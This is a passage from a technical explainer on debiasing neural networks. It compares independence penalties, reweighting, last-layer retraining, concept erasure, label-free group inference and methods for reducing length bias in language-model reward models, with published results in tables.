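The covariance between the best classifier's output and the bias is zero only if the data are unbiased, the signal never varies, or the label doesn't depend on the signal. Otherwise, a penalty on overall dependence pushes the network away from the best classifier. A penalty within each class doesn't, because the best classifier's output is constant within a class and so can't be correlated with the bias there.

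Reimers and colleagues tested three measures of dependence, mutual information, the Hilbert–Schmidt criterion and maximum correlation, each in an overall and a within-class version. The Hilbert–Schmidt criterion compares how similar examples are in their features with how similar they are in the bias. Maximum correlation is the strongest correlation between any function of the features and any function of the bias. Each image showed a cross or a square in green or violet. In training, every cross was green and every square violet. The label was either shape, with colour as the bias, or colour, with shape as the bias. The table gives accuracy on test images where shape and colour were unrelated.

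| Measure | Shape task, overall | Shape task, within class | Colour task, overall | Colour task, within class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 58.3% | 84.0% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Hilbert–Schmidt | 74.4% | 84.6% | 59.0% | 86.8% |
| Maximum correlation | 75.7% | 85.4% | 80.7% | 86.7% |

Ordinary training reached 81.9% on shape and 79.1% on colour. The within-class version did better than ordinary training in all six cases, while the overall version did worse in four of them. Reimers and colleagues chose the settings using unbiased validation images, which an engineer with only skewed data would not have.

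Although every cross was green, the greens varied slightly, so the within-class penalty could discourage features that followed this variation. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Coditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021), a longer preprint, explains that the researchers added random noise to the hue of each pixel and used the average colour as the bias.

Reimers and colleagues also trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with fur colour as the bias, at eleven levels of skew. On the eight training sets with a partial skew, the overall Hilbert–Schmidt penalty lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points compared with ordinary training, while the within-class penalty raised it by 0.9. When all dogs had one fur colour and all cats the other, the within-class penalty made little difference, and accuracy stayed near 61%. A two-valued bias that matches the class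 perfectly does not vary within a class, so even a classifier that uses only fur colour meets the within-class condition and incurs no penalty.

### Reweighting the examples

Another repair is to weight the training images so that the bias and the task label become independent. Each image with bias $b$ and label $y$ receives the weight

$$w(b,y)=\frac{P(b)\,P(y)}{P(b,y)} .$$

In a 95/5 dataset with equally common classes and groups, each common combination of class and group gets a weight of 0.53 and each rare one a weight of 10. The label rates are then equal in the weighted data, so the bound is zero and a perfect classifier can satisfy the ordinary confusion loss. The weights that Alvi and colleagues use make men and women count equally overall but leave the correlation between gender and age in place, so the label rates still differ.

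Reweighting reduces the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 19% of the number of images, so an average over 50,000 weighted images is about as precise as one over 9,500 unweighted images. Reweighting also cannot help if a combination is missing from the data.

Wang and colleagues' tests of oversampling, which has a similar effect, show when this matters. Oversampling gave the best result on CelebA, which is large and moderately skewed. On CIFAR-10S it helped only slightly, and without random cropping and flipping it reached just 79.2%, because the network memorised the few rare examples. When they replaced the grey pictures with ImageNet pictures of the same classes, oversampling did slightly worse than ordinary training (78.6% compared with 79.4%). They did not combine oversampling with a confusion loss. Zhao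 and Gordon suggest such a combination as future work, with weights that balance the label rates while the network learns invariant features.

### Unlearning only where the groups overlap

Dinsdale and colleagues apply the main loss to all the data but compute the bias classification and confusion losses only on a subset where the bias and the task are less correlated. For brain age, this subset consists of scans from people in the age range that both scanners cover. They tested this by selecting scans from UK Biobank and OASIS so that the ages overlapped by only 5, 10 or 15 years. The test scans covered the whole age range. The table gives the average error in predicted age and a classifier's accuracy at identifying the scanner, where chance is 50%.

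| Overlap | Training | UK Biobank | OASIS | Scanner accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Ordinary | 16.5 years | 15.5 years | 100% |
| 5 years | Unlearning on all scans | 6.1 years | 4.4 years | 58% |
| 5 years | Unlearning on the overlap | 5.5 years | 4.4 years | 53% |
| 10 years | Ordinary | 9.7 years | 13.6 years | 100% |
| 10 years | Unlearning on all scans | 4.2 years | 4.3 years | 56% |
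| 10 years | Unlearning on the overlap | 3.9 years | 4.0 years | 52% |
| 15 years | Ordinary | 8.9 years | 10.4 years | 100% |
| 15 years | Unlearning on all scans | 3.8 years | 4.4 years | 57% |
| 15 years | Unlearning on the overlap | 3.8 years | 4.0 years | 50% |

Even unlearning on all the scans was far better than ordinary training, despite the strong correlation between age and scanner. The ordinary network could use the scanner to predict age, which failed badly on test scans of people outside the usual age range for their scanner. Some of the improvement may come from Dinsdale and colleagues' main loss, which counts both collections equally. They report no control for this with the skewed collections.

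Restricting the unlearning to the overlap brought a further gain, which was largest where the overlap was smallest. On UK Biobank, the gain was 0.6 years with a 5-year overlap, 0.3 years with 10 and less than 0.1 years with 15. The gains on OASIS, of up to 0.4 years, are less certain because that test set has only 217 scans.

A second experiment shows that a correlation between the bias and the task matters more than a correlation between two biases. When Dinsdale and colleagues made sex correlate with age, removing sex information on all the scans caused the instability described earlier. Age-prediction errors were 5.3 years on UK Biobank and 5.6 on OASIS, compared with 3.5 and 4.9 for ordinary training, and the scanner remained fully recognisable. When unlearning used a balanced subset, the errors were 3.5 and 4.5 years, and classifiers identified both sex and scanner little better than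 chance. When sex correlated with the scanner instead of age, unlearning on all the scans worked as well as on a balanced subset.

The same idea can help with diagnosis. If one hospital scanned most of the patients, Dinsdale and colleagues suggest unlearning the scanner only on healthy people, because their scans contain no signs of the disease that could identify the scanner. The scans used for unlearning could also come from a separate study that used the same scanners and settings. If the groups don't overlap at all, the method requires these extra scans.

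### Which independence to ask for

Requiring independence within each class isn't always right either. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) start from the goal that changing only the bias should leave the prediction unchanged. Researchers can rarely observe the same example with a different bias, so the paper describes the pattern that a classifier meeting this goal would produce in ordinary data, which depends on the causal relationships among the bias, the label and the input.

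In many tasks, the label causes the input. For example, a person's age affects how their face looks. The parts of the photograph that gender doesn't affect still depend on age. Because age correlates with gender in the training data, those parts correlate with gender too, but only through age. This correlation disappears among people of the same age, so the features should be independent of the bias within each class.

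In other tasks, the input causes the label. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting how many readers will vote a product review helpful, without relying on whether the review is positive. Suppose book reviewers are more cheerful than clothing reviewers, and book buyers also vote reviews helpful more often. Tone and votes are then correlated because both depend on the type of product, although the useful content of a review may have nothing to do with its tone. A classifier that relies only on content should therefore be independent of tone overall.

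Requiring independence within each class would be a mistake in this case. A gloomy review with many votes probably earned them through its content, while a cheerful one may owe some of them to generous book buyers. Content and tone are therefore correlated among reviews with many votes, and a within-class penalty would discourage the network from using content. But if tone and votes are correlated only because of which reviews ended up in the dataset, and not because tone affects votes, independence within each class is the right condition.

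Veitch and colleagues tested both conditions on language models with a penalty on the distance between distributions, and note that adversarial training could serve the same purpose. In one test, they altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews to add a spurious cue to the star rating. The rating causes the text here, because people write reviews to explain their scores. Changing the cue altered 1.4% of predictions with the best within-class penalty and 2.8% with the best overall penalty. The overall penalty also reduced accuracy. When the task was to recognise clothing reviews regardless of their tone, the overall penalty made predictions more sensitive to tone than ordinary training did. For predicting helpful votes, where the text causes the label, the overall penalty gave the best results on data with a different skew.

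By this reasoning, most of the image tasks discussed here require independence within each class, because age changes the brain and the face, disease changes the skin, and the kind of object determines what a picture shows. The standard confusion loss pushes toward overall independence, which is the wrong condition on skewed data. Wang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10S and CelebA are evidence against that version of the loss, but they don't show how a within-class version would have performed.

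Meeting the right condition doesn't guarantee that a classifier ignores the bias. Veitch and colleagues point out that the condition applies only to whole distributions, while the goal is to ignore the bias on every example. A classifier could respond to the bias in opposite ways for different people and still produce the same distribution of answers in each group. It could also respond to values of the bias that never appeared in training.

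These arguments also depend on the link between the bias and the label being an accident of the data. Reimers and colleagues give a counterexample, a system that predicts absence from work and should ignore pregnancy. Sex affects absence in the real world as well as in the training set, so a perfectly accurate prediction would differ between men and women. In fairness research, overall independence is called *demographic parity*, and independence within each class is called *equalised odds*. For a yes-or-no decision, equalised odds requires equal rates of true and false positives in each group, as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) explains. A perfectly accurate prediction of absence would satisfy equalised odds but violate demographic parity, so the employer has to decide which kind of fairness it wants before anyone can choose the loss.

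## Other ways to deal with a known bias

A confusion loss is meant to remove the bias from the features. Most other methods are meant only to keep the main head from using the bias, which is easier and often sufficient.

| Method | Labels it needs | What it changes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias heads with a confusion loss | Bias labels, possibly from a separate dataset | Backbone and main head | Invariant features, if the heads are ideal and the bias classes balanced |
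| Rebalancing | Task and bias labels for every training image | The mix of training examples | The bias no longer predicts the task label in the rebalanced data |
| Worst-group training | Task and bias labels for every training image | Backbone and main head | At its optimum, the lowest possible loss for the worst-served group in the training data |
| Last-layer retraining | Task and bias labels for a small balanced set | Main head only | Nothing about the features |
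| Closed-form erasure | Bias labels for a set of embeddings | The embeddings, then the main head | No linear classifier can predict the bias better than a constant answer on that set |

Worst-group training divides the data into groups, one for each combination of task label and bias. If $L_g$ is the average main loss in group $g$, the aim is to find the weights $\theta$ that give

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\,L_g(\theta).$$

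The standard version, GroupDRO (2019), gives more weight to groups with a high current loss, so it concentrates on the hard ones. Rebalancing sets its weights from group sizes alone, so it gives two equally rare groups the same weight even if one is harder to learn. Neither method requires the features to be free of information about the bias.

### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining starts with a network trained in the ordinary way. The engineer freezes the backbone, discards the main head and trains a new one on a small set with equal numbers of images from every group. This can work because a network trained on skewed data often learns good features for the real task as well as for the shortcut. The new head can give more weight to the features for the real task.

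The best-known version is deep feature reweighting (DFR, 2022). Deng and colleagues tested it on their blond-hair task, where gender is the bias. DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 43.9% to 80.6%, but a probe could still identify gender from the frozen features 91.9% of the time. When they trained another head on the same features with the ordinary skewed data, its worst-group accuracy was only 42.2%.

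The improvement also disappears if ordinary training of the whole network resumes. After 30 more epochs on the skewed data, worst-group accuracy was 43.7% for the network previously trained with DFR and 42.6% for the one previously trained with GroupDRO.

Deng and colleagues tried to make the improvement last by adding a penalty on the features. Let $\mu_{c,1}$ and $\mu_{c,0}$ be the average embeddings of men and women in class $c$. With $C$ classes and $d$ features, the penalty is

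$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\lVert\mu_{c,1}-\mu_{c,0}\rVert^2}{d}.$$

Like the within-class confusion loss, this penalty compares only images with the same task label. It needs no bias head, but it aligns only the averages. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Blond hair | UrbanCars | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.9% | 56.7% | 79.0% |
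| Ordinary, with penalty | 54.6% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| DFR | 80.6% | 78.1% | 91.3% |
| DFR, with penalty | 81.9% | 83.9% | 91.4% |
| GroupDRO | 86.3% | 74.1% | 88.8% |
| GroupDRO, with penalty | 88.0% | 87.5% | 89.9% |

The penalty helped most on UrbanCars, where two cues are misleading. In the blond-hair task, it made little difference to the accuracy of DFR and GroupDRO but changed the features. With GroupDRO, adding the penalty raised the worst-group accuracy of a new head trained on skewed data from 40.7% to 64.1% and lowered the gender probe's accuracy from 92.5% to 72.2%.

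The protection did not reliably last when the whole network was trained further. After the 30 extra epochs, GroupDRO with the penalty had fallen to 44.4%. DFR with the penalty was still at 63.5%, but with a standard deviation of 12.7 points between runs.

Changing the features also removed information that another task might need. With GroupDRO, the penalty lowered a probe's accuracy at detecting lipstick from 88.4% to 67.8%, because lipstick is strongly correlated with gender. Accuracy at detecting narrow eyes, which are almost unrelated to gender, hardly changed. DFR on its own avoids this loss because it does not change the backbone.

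### Erasing the bias in closed form

If the backbone is frozen, an engineer can compute a transformation that removes the bias from the embeddings without adversarial training. One such method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE, 2023), provably prevents every linear classifier from predicting the bias.

A linear classifier can't use the embeddings to predict the bias if every bias class has the same average embedding. The classifier computes a score $w\cdot f+c$ from the embedding $f$, so its average score is then the same for every class. Because cross-entropy is convex, its loss can't be lower than if it gave that average score to every image. For two classes, subtracting each embedding's component along the line between the two averages makes the averages equal. LEACE makes the class averages equal with the smallest change to the embeddings, measured by squared distance.

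This guarantee avoids having a bias head that lags behind the backbone, but it doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Enforcing it can also reduce accuracy on the task if the bias and the task are correlated, as Holstege and colleagues found with Waterbirds. They varied how strongly bird type was correlated with background in the training data, and tested on data without that correlation. When the training data had no correlation either, accuracy in the worst group was 87.6% after LEACE and 87.3% after ordinary training. When 90% of the training birds on each background were of the usual type, it was 61.1% after LEACE and 72.4% after ordinary training.

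A short calculation explains the failure. Suppose a linear head's score rises on average by $t$ for a waterbird and by $s$ for a water background. Waterbirds make up 90% of the pictures with water and 10% of those with land. The average score is then $0.9t+s$ on water and $0.1t$ on land. LEACE makes these equal, so

$$s=-0.8t.$$

A water background has to lower the head's waterbird score. Waterbirds on water then score only $0.2t$ more than landbirds on land, so the head can barely separate the two most common kinds of picture. The two rare kinds, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, are $1.8t$ apart. Holstege and colleagues' results at 90% skew fit this pattern.

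| Test pictures | Ordinary training | LEACE | Linear adversary | Joint Subspace Estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 98.4% | 61.1% | 97.7% | 91.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 77.5% | 91.1% | 70.9% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds on land | 72.9% | 95.4% | 76.8% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 92.0% | 78.6% | 93.4% | 88.8% |

The linear adversary left most of the original bias in place, while LEACE reversed it. If the engineer weighted the examples to remove the skew before calculating the transformation, the same equation would give $s=0$ and the conflict would disappear.

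Holstege and colleagues instead propose Joint Subspace Estimation, which trains one linear classifier for the bird and one for the background together, and requires their directions to be at right angles. It then removes a direction only if statistical tests show that it predicts the background, and does so better than it predicts the bird. This kept worst-group accuracy at 87.8% even at 90% skew. On photographs of celebrities, however, worst-group accuracy fell from 80.9% without skew to 74.4% at 90% skew. On a language task, the method did no better than LEACE. Holstege and colleagues suspect that the features for the task and the bias overlapped in the language model's embeddings, which would violate the method's assumption.

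### A 2026 benchmark on medical images

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared rebalancing, adversarial training and three other methods on the same data. They used three tasks, each with one known bias:

- **Handwritten digits:** tell 0–4 from 5–9, with thin or thick handwriting as the bias.
- **Chest X-rays:** detect fluid around the lungs in the CheXpert collection, with the patient's sex as the bias.
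- **Retinal scans:** detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina, with an artificial image filter as the bias.

In the main experiment, 95% of the training images followed the misleading pattern. For example, nearly all the X-rays with fluid came from men and nearly all those without it came from women. In the hardest test, 95% of the images had the combinations that were rare in training.

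The adversarial method was gradient reversal, not the confusion loss. The other three methods divide the embedding into two parts, one for the task and one for the bias, and penalise dependence between the parts:

- **Distance correlation** checks whether images that are far apart in one part also tend to be far apart in the other. It is zero only if the parts are independent.
- **MINE** trains an extra network to estimate the mutual information between the parts.
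- **Maximum mean discrepancy** measures the difference between two distributions.

Müller and Berens also combined each method with rebalancing, which repeated images from the rare combinations. The table gives the AUC on the reversed tests, averaged over five training runs. The last column shows how accurately a probe identified sex from the task features of the X-rays, where chance is 50%.

| Method | Digits | X-rays | Retinal scans | Sex from X-ray features |
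|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Gradient reversal | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Gradient reversal and rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| MINE | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
| MINE and rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% |
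| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy and rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% |

Gradient reversal did better than ordinary training in every task, but it did much worse than rebalancing on the X-rays, the only task with a natural bias. It did slightly better than rebalancing on the retinal scans, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

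Zhao and Gordon suggested combining invariant features with balanced weights. On the X-rays, adding rebalancing to gradient reversal raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.72, but rebalancing alone reached 0.84. The combination hid the patients' sex better than rebalancing alone but detected the disease less well.

Distance correlation benefited much more from rebalancing, rising from 0.49 to 0.85 on the X-rays. Rebalancing removes the conflict between independence and accuracy that arises on skewed data. Müller and Berens recommend combining the two, but the advantage over rebalancing alone was negligible on the X-rays and only 0.01 on the digits. The advantage was larger on the retinal scans, where the combination was also much more consistent than rebalancing alone, whose AUC had a standard deviation of 0.09 between runs.

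MINE worked well without rebalancing, although it should face the same conflict. MINE probably didn't make the two parts independent on the training data. A probe on its task features recognised the digit group 90% of the time on balanced data, above the 76% limit for invariant predictions at this skew. MINE estimates a lower bound on the mutual information, so the estimate can be low even when some dependence remains.

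Müller and Berens suggest that maximum mean discrepancy did badly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A more basic problem seems to be that the penalty in their formula is lowest when the two parts have the same distribution, which doesn't make them independent. Two identical copies of the features would minimize it while being completely dependent. On the retinal scans, after this penalty and rebalancing, a probe could identify the filter from the task features 96% of the time, up from 84% after ordinary training.

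The researchers also varied the skew between 70% and 98%. On the digits, no method helped much until the skew passed 85%, and on the retinal scans the improvements began at about 90%. On the X-rays, several methods helped even at 70% to 85%. Gradient reversal without rebalancing got worse on the X-rays once the skew passed 90%, but the combined version stayed stable up to 98%.

On the X-rays, training converged in 2 minutes with rebalancing, 3 with distance correlation plus rebalancing, 19 with gradient reversal and 52 with MINE. On the digits, MINE took more than eight hours.

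The benchmark is a limited guide to bias heads because its embeddings had only four features, compared with thousands in the face networks, and it didn't test the confusion loss. Still, it is strong evidence that a new method should have to beat rebalancing, not just ordinary training.

### When the bias has no labels

All these methods need bias labels. Without labels, an engineer can try to infer which training examples contradict the bias. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this by looking for examples whose features resemble those of the wrong class.

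A simplified version of their model has two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and an embedding with two features. The task feature equals $y$. The bias feature equals $Ba$, where $B$ is the strength of the bias and $a$ equals $y$ in a share $q$ of the examples and $-y$ in the rest. With $B=2$ and $q=0.95$, the method works as follows:

1. **Find the average embedding of each class.** The averages are $(1.8,1)$ and $(-1.8,-1)$. The bias feature dominates because most examples in a class share the same value of it.
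2. **Split each class by the nearest average.** In class 1, the usual examples are at $(2,1)$ and the exceptions at $(-2,1)$. The squared distance from an exception to its own class's average is 14.44, but to the other class's average it is only 4.04. The exceptions therefore reveal themselves by being closer to the wrong class.
3. **Average the two groups with equal weight.** The result for class 1 is $(0,1)$, which has no bias component. It is the average that unskewed data would give.
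4. **Rescale the features.** The method learns one multiplier and one offset for each feature, which move every example towards the corrected average of its class. Here the best multipliers are 0 for the bias feature and 1 for the task feature.
5. **Train a new main head.** It uses the rescaled features and equal numbers of usual examples and exceptions. An exception counts only if the rescaling has moved it back to its own class.

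The split works in this model only if

$$(2q-1)B^2>1.$$

At 95% skew, the bias can be detected only if $B$ is greater than about 1.05, meaning the bias feature is slightly stronger than the task feature. At 60% skew, the bias feature has to be more than twice as strong. Another problem with real data is that a mislabelled or unusual example can also be closer to the wrong class.

On Waterbirds, this method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 91.1%. When the researchers replaced the inferred groups with random ones in the feature-rescaling step, worst-group accuracy was 74.0%, so most of the improvement depended on finding the right examples. On chest X-rays, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%, compared with 74.5% for GroupDRO with bias labels. The backbone stays frozen, so the correction takes only seconds once the features are available.

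The 2026 successor, *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, looks for exceptions in several networks' features, since a bias that is hard to see in one network may be obvious in another. The table compares both methods with two that use bias labels. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify how two sentences are related, and the bias is negation words. In CivilComments, the task is to classify whether an online comment is toxic, and the bias is mentions of demographic groups.

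| Method | Uses bias labels | Waterbirds | Blond hair | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 72.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 57.1% |
| GroupDRO | yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| DFR | yes | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| *Let Samples Speak* | no | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% |
| *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* | no | 93.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 80.5% |

The newest method matches or beats the methods that use labels on three of the four tests. However, differences of a few points mean little because results for the same method vary between implementations. For example, Deng and colleagues reached only 81.3% with DFR on blond hair, compared with 88.3% in the table for the same method and type of network.

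Some methods also use bias labels indirectly. *Let Samples Speak* lists two competing methods, JTT and AFR, as needing no bias labels, but its successor lists both as using them on the validation data. An engineer without any bias labels could not reproduce the JTT and AFR results.

Working without labels can be an advantage when nobody knows which property matters. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* tested emotion recognition on voice recordings and grouped the speakers in five ways by sex, race and age. Its method raised accuracy in the worst group from 59.6% to 67.0%, averaged over the five groupings. GroupDRO averaged 59.2% with a separate network trained for each grouping, although the researchers did not tune those networks.

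### Length bias in reward models

Bias heads have a close relative in the training of language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to score a language model's answers, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are its scores for the preferred and the rejected answer, its loss is

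$$L_{\text{pref}}=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

People tend to prefer longer answers, so the reward model can learn to use length as a proxy for quality. The language model then learns to write longer answers.

ODIN (2024) puts two heads on the reward model's shared features. It trains one head's score to correlate with length and the other's, the quality score, to be uncorrelated with length. It then discards the length head and uses only the quality score. The length head captures the preference for long answers separately from quality, but unlike a bias head with a confusion loss, it doesn't remove information about length from the shared features.

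ODIN measures the link with length by the Pearson correlation, which for a score $r$ and a length $\ell$ is

$$\rho(r,\ell)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,\ell)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r)\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}}.$$

This suits the problem better than a confusion loss because length is continuous, and a confusion loss would need arbitrary bins and a classifier to predict them. The developers also need only one number, the score, to be free of the bias. They can measure the score's correlation with length directly in each batch, without a classifier that might be too weak or out of date. The reward model can't lower this correlation by shrinking its scores, whereas shrinking the backbone's features can sometimes stop a bias head from detecting the bias.

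However, the Pearson correlation detects only linear relationships. If answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens (words or parts of words) score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero, although the score depends on length.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, address this with a small extra network $g$ that predicts the score from length alone. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train $g$ to make $|\rho(r,g(\ell))|$ as large as possible. After that, they alternate every eight steps between updating $g$ in this way and updating the reward model to minimise

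$$L_{\text{pref}}+|\rho(r,g(\ell))|.$$

Each network stays fixed while the other trains, as in the alternation between a bias head and a backbone. The best possible $g$ predicts the average score at each length, which gives a correlation of

$$\max_g\rho(r,g(\ell))=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid\ell]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}}.$$

This is zero only if answers of every length have the same average score, so with an ideal $g$, the penalty detects curved relationships as well as straight ones. It doesn't require full independence, since the scores could still vary more at some lengths than at others.

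Zhao and colleagues found that the reward rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly.

They tested the method on reward models built from two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. People preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. The table shows how often the reward models chose the preferred answer. The length penalty, a simpler method, subtracts a fixed amount per token from the score.

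| Reward model | Qwen, longer answer preferred | Qwen, shorter answer preferred | Gemma, longer answer preferred | Gemma, shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The alternating method came closest to treating the two kinds of pair equally. Overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 70.1% to 69.8% with Qwen and rising from 66.4% to 67.3% with Gemma. If both kinds of pair had equal weight, accuracy would rise by about one point with Qwen and 3.5 points with Gemma.

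Zhao and colleagues then used the reward models to choose the best of eight answers to each question. GPT-4 compared the chosen answers with those of the original language model, and a statistical correction removed GPT-4's own preference for longer answers. With Qwen, the corrected win rate was 68.3% for the ordinary reward model, 71.4% for ODIN and 72.6% for the alternating method. The average answer shrank from 148 tokens to 115 with ODIN and 125 with the alternating method. With Gemma, the win rates were 62.9%, 63.5% and 66.7%, and the alternating method shortened the average answer from 179 tokens to 123.

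When the researchers trained the language models on the reward models' preferences, the corrected win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2% with Qwen and from 57.4% to 59.5% with Gemma. Answers became about 30% shorter. The researchers don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences from ODIN are uncertain.

A reward model could also lower the correlation penalty while still preferring the longer answer to each question. The correlation is computed over a batch of different questions, so the model could reduce it by lowering the scores of all answers to questions that usually need long answers. If it lowered every answer to a question by the same amount, the preference loss wouldn't change, because that loss compares only answers to the same question. The more even accuracy in the table shows that the reward models did more than this, since such a shift can't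 change which answer scores higher.

Zhao and colleagues also question whether the correlation with length should be zero. Some questions need a detailed explanation, and some users ask for one, so longer answers may be better on average. Removing the whole correlation would then penalise good answers for being thorough.
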